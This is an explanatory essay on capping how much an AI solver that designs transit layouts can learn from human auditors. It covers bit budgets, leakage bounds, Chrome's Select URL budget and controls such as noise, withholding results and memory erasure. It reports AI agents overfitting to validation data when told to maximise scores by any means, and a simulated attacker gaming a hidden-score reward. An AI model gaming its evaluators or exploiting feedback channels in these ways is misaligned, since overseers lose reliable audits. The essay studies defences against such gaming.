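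Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, lets a researcher study the training data freely but controls access to the holdout set. When the researcher asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm

1. computes the average on both sets;
2. returns the training figure if the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold;
3. otherwise returns the holdout figure with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget of disagreements.

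The holdout mechanism stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The researcher learns little from agreement, only that a number they already had is about right. The number of questions that a holdout set of n items can support can therefore grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A researcher who used an ordinary holdout set to help select 500 attributes got an apparent accuracy of over 63% on that set. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and its estimates were off by no more than about 4 percentage points. They used looser settings than the proof requires. In a second test, where 20 attributes were weakly related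 to the label, a researcher using Thresholdout could still find a good model.

SparseValidate suits audits better than Thresholdout. Thresholdout's guarantee relies on averages over many data points, and it lets the researcher learn about the population, which an audit has to prevent. Engineers could still borrow Thresholdout's idea of staying silent unless something is wrong. For example, the solver could submit a forecast of each layout's travel times, and the auditors could reply only if their measurements differed from the forecast.

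### A budget for the transit solver

Suppose the engineers accept a 0.1% risk that the panel ever chooses a flawed layout, and they put p at one in a million. Feedback can then multiply the risk by at most 0.1% / 0.0001% = 1,000, which gives a budget of log2 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits.

A menu adds a complication, because eight layouts give the panel eight chances at once to choose a flawed one. As before, the solver's plan forms a tree of menus. Each layout in the tree depends only on the history that leads to it, so the assumption about p applies to every one. By the union bound,

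chance that the panel ever chooses a flawed layout ≤ p × number of layouts in the tree.

For three menus of eight, the tree contains 8 layouts on the first menu, 64 on the eight possible second menus, and 512 on the 64 possible third menus. That is 584 layouts, so the risk is at most 0.058%. The engineers can afford any plan with up to 1,000:

| Plan | Layouts in the tree | Limit on the risk | Average rank of the best layout on a menu |
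| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One menu of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100% | better than 99.9% of layouts |
| Three menus of 8 | 584 | 0.058% | 89% |
| Four menus of 4 | 340 | 0.034% | 80% |
| Eight menus of 2 | 510 | 0.051% | 67% |
| Nine single layouts, each accepted or rejected | 511 | 0.051% | 50% |
| Up to 44 single layouts, stopping after two rejections | 990 | 0.099% | 50% |

The last column assumes that layouts vary independently in quality, so the best of k is better than a fraction k/(k + 1) of all layouts on average.

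For one city, a single large menu looks best because it offers the most choice and there is no later menu in which the solver could exploit the pick. For several cities, the engineers have to trade the quality of each layout against the number of cities served. Three menus of eight give each of three cities a good layout, while eight menus of two serve eight cities but give each panel much less to choose from.

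Large menus also raise p, because nobody checks 1,000 layouts as carefully as eight, and auditors who hurry miss more flaws. If haste makes them ten times as likely to miss one, the limit for the menu of 1,000 rises to 1%. Three menus of eight would then be safer, even though they give the solver a chance to learn.

The budget also has to cover other leaks. Choosing between four versions of the solver multiplies the number of possible layouts by four, so three menus of eight now involve 2,336 layouts, which is too many. Two menus of eight involve 4 × (8 + 64) = 288 and still fit. Timing and comments would need their own entries, and cities that pool their logs share one budget. The brief can reveal far more information than any budget could cover, so the engineers have to allow for it when they estimate p, by asking how often a flawed layout would pass if its designer had read the brief but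 received no feedback.

These figures are worst cases, and evidence from test data suggests that ordinary use often does less harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a study of over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a data science site, that found little substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had earlier written that the final results of Kaggle competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, AI research agents overfitted badly only when they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. A budget is meant for a solver that might behave like that, so the engineers can't rely on the milder results.

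### Keeping the account

Google's Chrome browser once used a similar budget. Its Select URL tool let a website choose which of several pages to show a visitor, using data about that visitor from other sites. According to Google's *Select URL overview*, a choice among eight pages used log2 8 = 3 bits, and each site had 12 bits a day. The browser deducted the bits only if the visitor clicked through to another page, because the choice stayed hidden until then. If too few bits remained, the browser showed the first page on the list.

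In an early version, if a site's selection script failed, the browser showed the first page and deducted only 1 bit from the site's budget. A site that wanted the first page anyway could make its script fail on purpose and use less of its budget. The developers closed this loophole by deducting the full amount whether or not the script succeeded, as they explain in Chromium's *[shared storage] charge log(|url|) bits budget regardless of script success/failure*.

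The transit engineers would make the same mistake if they charged 3 bits for a pick from eight layouts and 1 bit for rejecting them all. Charges can differ between responses, but they have to satisfy Kraft's inequality, a rule from coding theory:

Σ 2^(−charge) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the possible responses. If every menu satisfies it, no more than 2^b transcripts can fit into a budget of b bits. Eight picks at 3 bits already add up to 1, so a rejection at 1 bit brings the total to 1.5. Charging all nine responses log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits works. For single layouts, so does charging 0.03 bits for an acceptance and 5.64 bits for a rejection, because 0.98 + 0.02 = 1. A hundred rounds with two rejections would then cost about 14.1 bits, somewhat more than the 12.3 from counting transcripts directly. The engineers must also stop before any round whose most expensive response would exceed the budget.

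Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire Select URL and several related tools, citing low adoption and feedback about the tools' expected value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The budget was workable in a major browser, but too few websites wanted to use a tool that came with it.

Engineers can also misread a good record as proof that a budget is safe. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that gets help from a cloud AI model without uploading the user's private documents, and that keeps a ledger counting each answer against a budget. In one test, a planted secret code never reached the cloud except in the answer itself. But the larger budget tested was 16 nats, or about 23 bits, which is more than the 20 bits needed to identify one code among a million. The paper therefore treats the result at that budget as an observation, not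 a guarantee. Similarly, a transit solver that has overrun its budget may keep passing honest audits for years, but the 2^b p limit no longer gives a reason to expect that.

### What each control costs

Take three menus of eight as the starting point, with p at one in a million. The limit on the risk is then 584 in a million, and engineers can lower it in several ways:

| Control | New limit, per million | Main cost |
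| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut each menu to four layouts | 84 | The panel has less choice |
| Stop after two menus | 72 | One city gets no layout |
| Add noise to the reported pick (ε = 1.1) | 73 | The solver hears the wrong pick 70% of the time |
| Draw at random from at least four acceptable layouts | 56 | The city may not get its favourite |
| Choose by a published formal rule | 24 | The rule may leave out something important |
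| Withhold every result | 24 | The solver can't improve |
| Erase the solver's memory between cities | 24 | The solver repeats its mistakes |

Given p, these limits are proved for controls that work exactly as described. The proof doesn't establish whether engineers could run them that way around a capable solver. The last three in particular are proposals that depend on conditions outside the theorem.

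Counting transcripts gives no credit for noise, because a noisy report can take as many values as an accurate one. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, prove a version of the guarantee that does. They replace the number of transcripts with 2^L, where L is the maximal leakage in bits:

chance of failure ≤ 2^L p.

The limit still grows with each round. Suppose a clerk uses randomised response to report the auditors' decision correctly 75% of the time. Each report then multiplies the limit by 1.5 instead of 2. After twenty rounds the limit is 0.33%, whereas accurate reports would leave no guarantee. The engineers can count only the clerk's noise towards this reduction, not the panel's own inconsistency.

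For a random draw, the panel marks every layout it finds acceptable, and the clerk chooses one by lottery. The city builds that layout, and the solver learns only which one was built. If the panel always marks at least m of the k layouts, each layout has at most a 1/m chance of being drawn, so the leakage is at most log2(k/m). With eight layouts and at least four marked, the limit is 1 bit instead of 3. The minimum has to be fixed beforehand, because a panel that is free to mark just one layout can still reveal the full 3 bits.

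A published formal rule could score layouts by cost, speed and walking distance, with the highest score winning. If the solver can calculate the scores itself, it learns nothing new from the result. But the rule becomes part of the brief, so the engineers have to raise p to allow for it. The solver can also aim for a high score at the expense of anything the rule omits, such as whether passengers feel safe at night. The panel may want to overrule the score in such cases, and each time it does, the solver learns something that wasn't in the rule.

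Withholding results works in experiments on test data. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) rewarded AI models for improving on a hidden set of puzzles, then simulated an attacker trying to earn reward without real improvement. When the attacker saw the exact score after every attempt, apparent progress exceeded real progress by 3.24 units, about twice the 1.64 that their theorem allows for sampling error. This happened in all 20 runs. The gap stayed below 1.64 when they revealed the score only once, rounded it, reported only improvements, or scored each attempt on a fresh sample of puzzles. The transit engineers could likewise keep every pick secret until the last city has its layout, as long as no updated street map reveals one.

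If the engineers erase the solver's memory after each city, the counts add up instead of multiplying. A hundred cities with a menu of eight each involve only 800 layouts, so the risk is at most 0.08%. Without erasure, a fourth menu of eight would bring the total to 4,680, over the budget of 1,000. The erasure has to be complete, because even a short note can defeat it. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents search for good ways to train a language model, then gave a description of one result to fresh agents with no memory of the search. A description of 16 tokens was enough for the fresh agents to reproduce the result's performance.

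They also used the reset to test for cheating. When an agent had overfitted to the validation examples, a fresh agent with a 128-token description of its method couldn't match its score. Of 102 results, the test flagged all 38 that were overfitted and wrongly flagged six others. Engineers could try the same test on a solver whose layouts keep winning. It might reveal a solver that had memorised many details about one panel, but not one that had learned to draw tidy maps, because that instruction is only a few words long and would fit in the description.

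### Whether a system on a budget can be useful

Critics of Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal object that a useful AI system needs a lot of information about what people want. A system could behave in a huge number of ways, and each bit that it interprets correctly halves the number that remain. A general instruction such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies only a few bits. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits, so developers who limit them will fall behind. Avoiding human models would then be realistic only if all developers agreed to it, or if one had a large enough lead to accept a less useful system.

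Defenders of the proposal reply that a system doesn't have to do everything people want, only enough safe things to be valuable, such as designing better transistors or scanning equipment. They also think such a system would be easier to supervise. When a system's job involves people, honest persuasion and manipulation can look alike from outside, but a system that designs transistors has no obvious reason to think about people. Some critics accept part of this argument, and expect a system that gets human feedback on transistors to learn mainly about transistors, and one that works in marketing to learn mainly about people.

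The objection is also about all the information the solver has, whereas the budget limits only what it gets from the auditors. Ten bits of feedback from auditors can select among about 1,000 behaviours, which would be far too little if the solver had no other guidance. But the solver can also use the brief and any amount of output from a traffic simulator, which may supply millions of bits about transit without revealing what the auditors tend to approve.

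Bertran and colleagues provide some evidence that a narrow task needs little feedback. They gave AI agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. After submitting a model, an agent learned only whether it beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores. For the tasks where they calculated a guarantee, they allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible transcripts, or 23.7 bits.

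That is more than twice the transit budget. It was acceptable because the validation sets contained thousands of examples, which made p much smaller than one in a million for errors of a few percentage points. The agents also began with broad knowledge of machine learning. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they needed little feedback on their models partly because they had 160,000 training examples. The experiment therefore supports using coarse feedback on narrow tasks, but not the stronger idea that a system can serve people well while knowing almost nothing about them.

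The transit solver falls between the transistor designer and the marketing system. A simulator can calculate journey times and tunnel costs, but not how many extra minutes passengers would accept for a more pleasant walk to the station. If the engineers can't write such preferences into the brief, the solver has to learn them from the panel, and ten bits will cover only a few of them.
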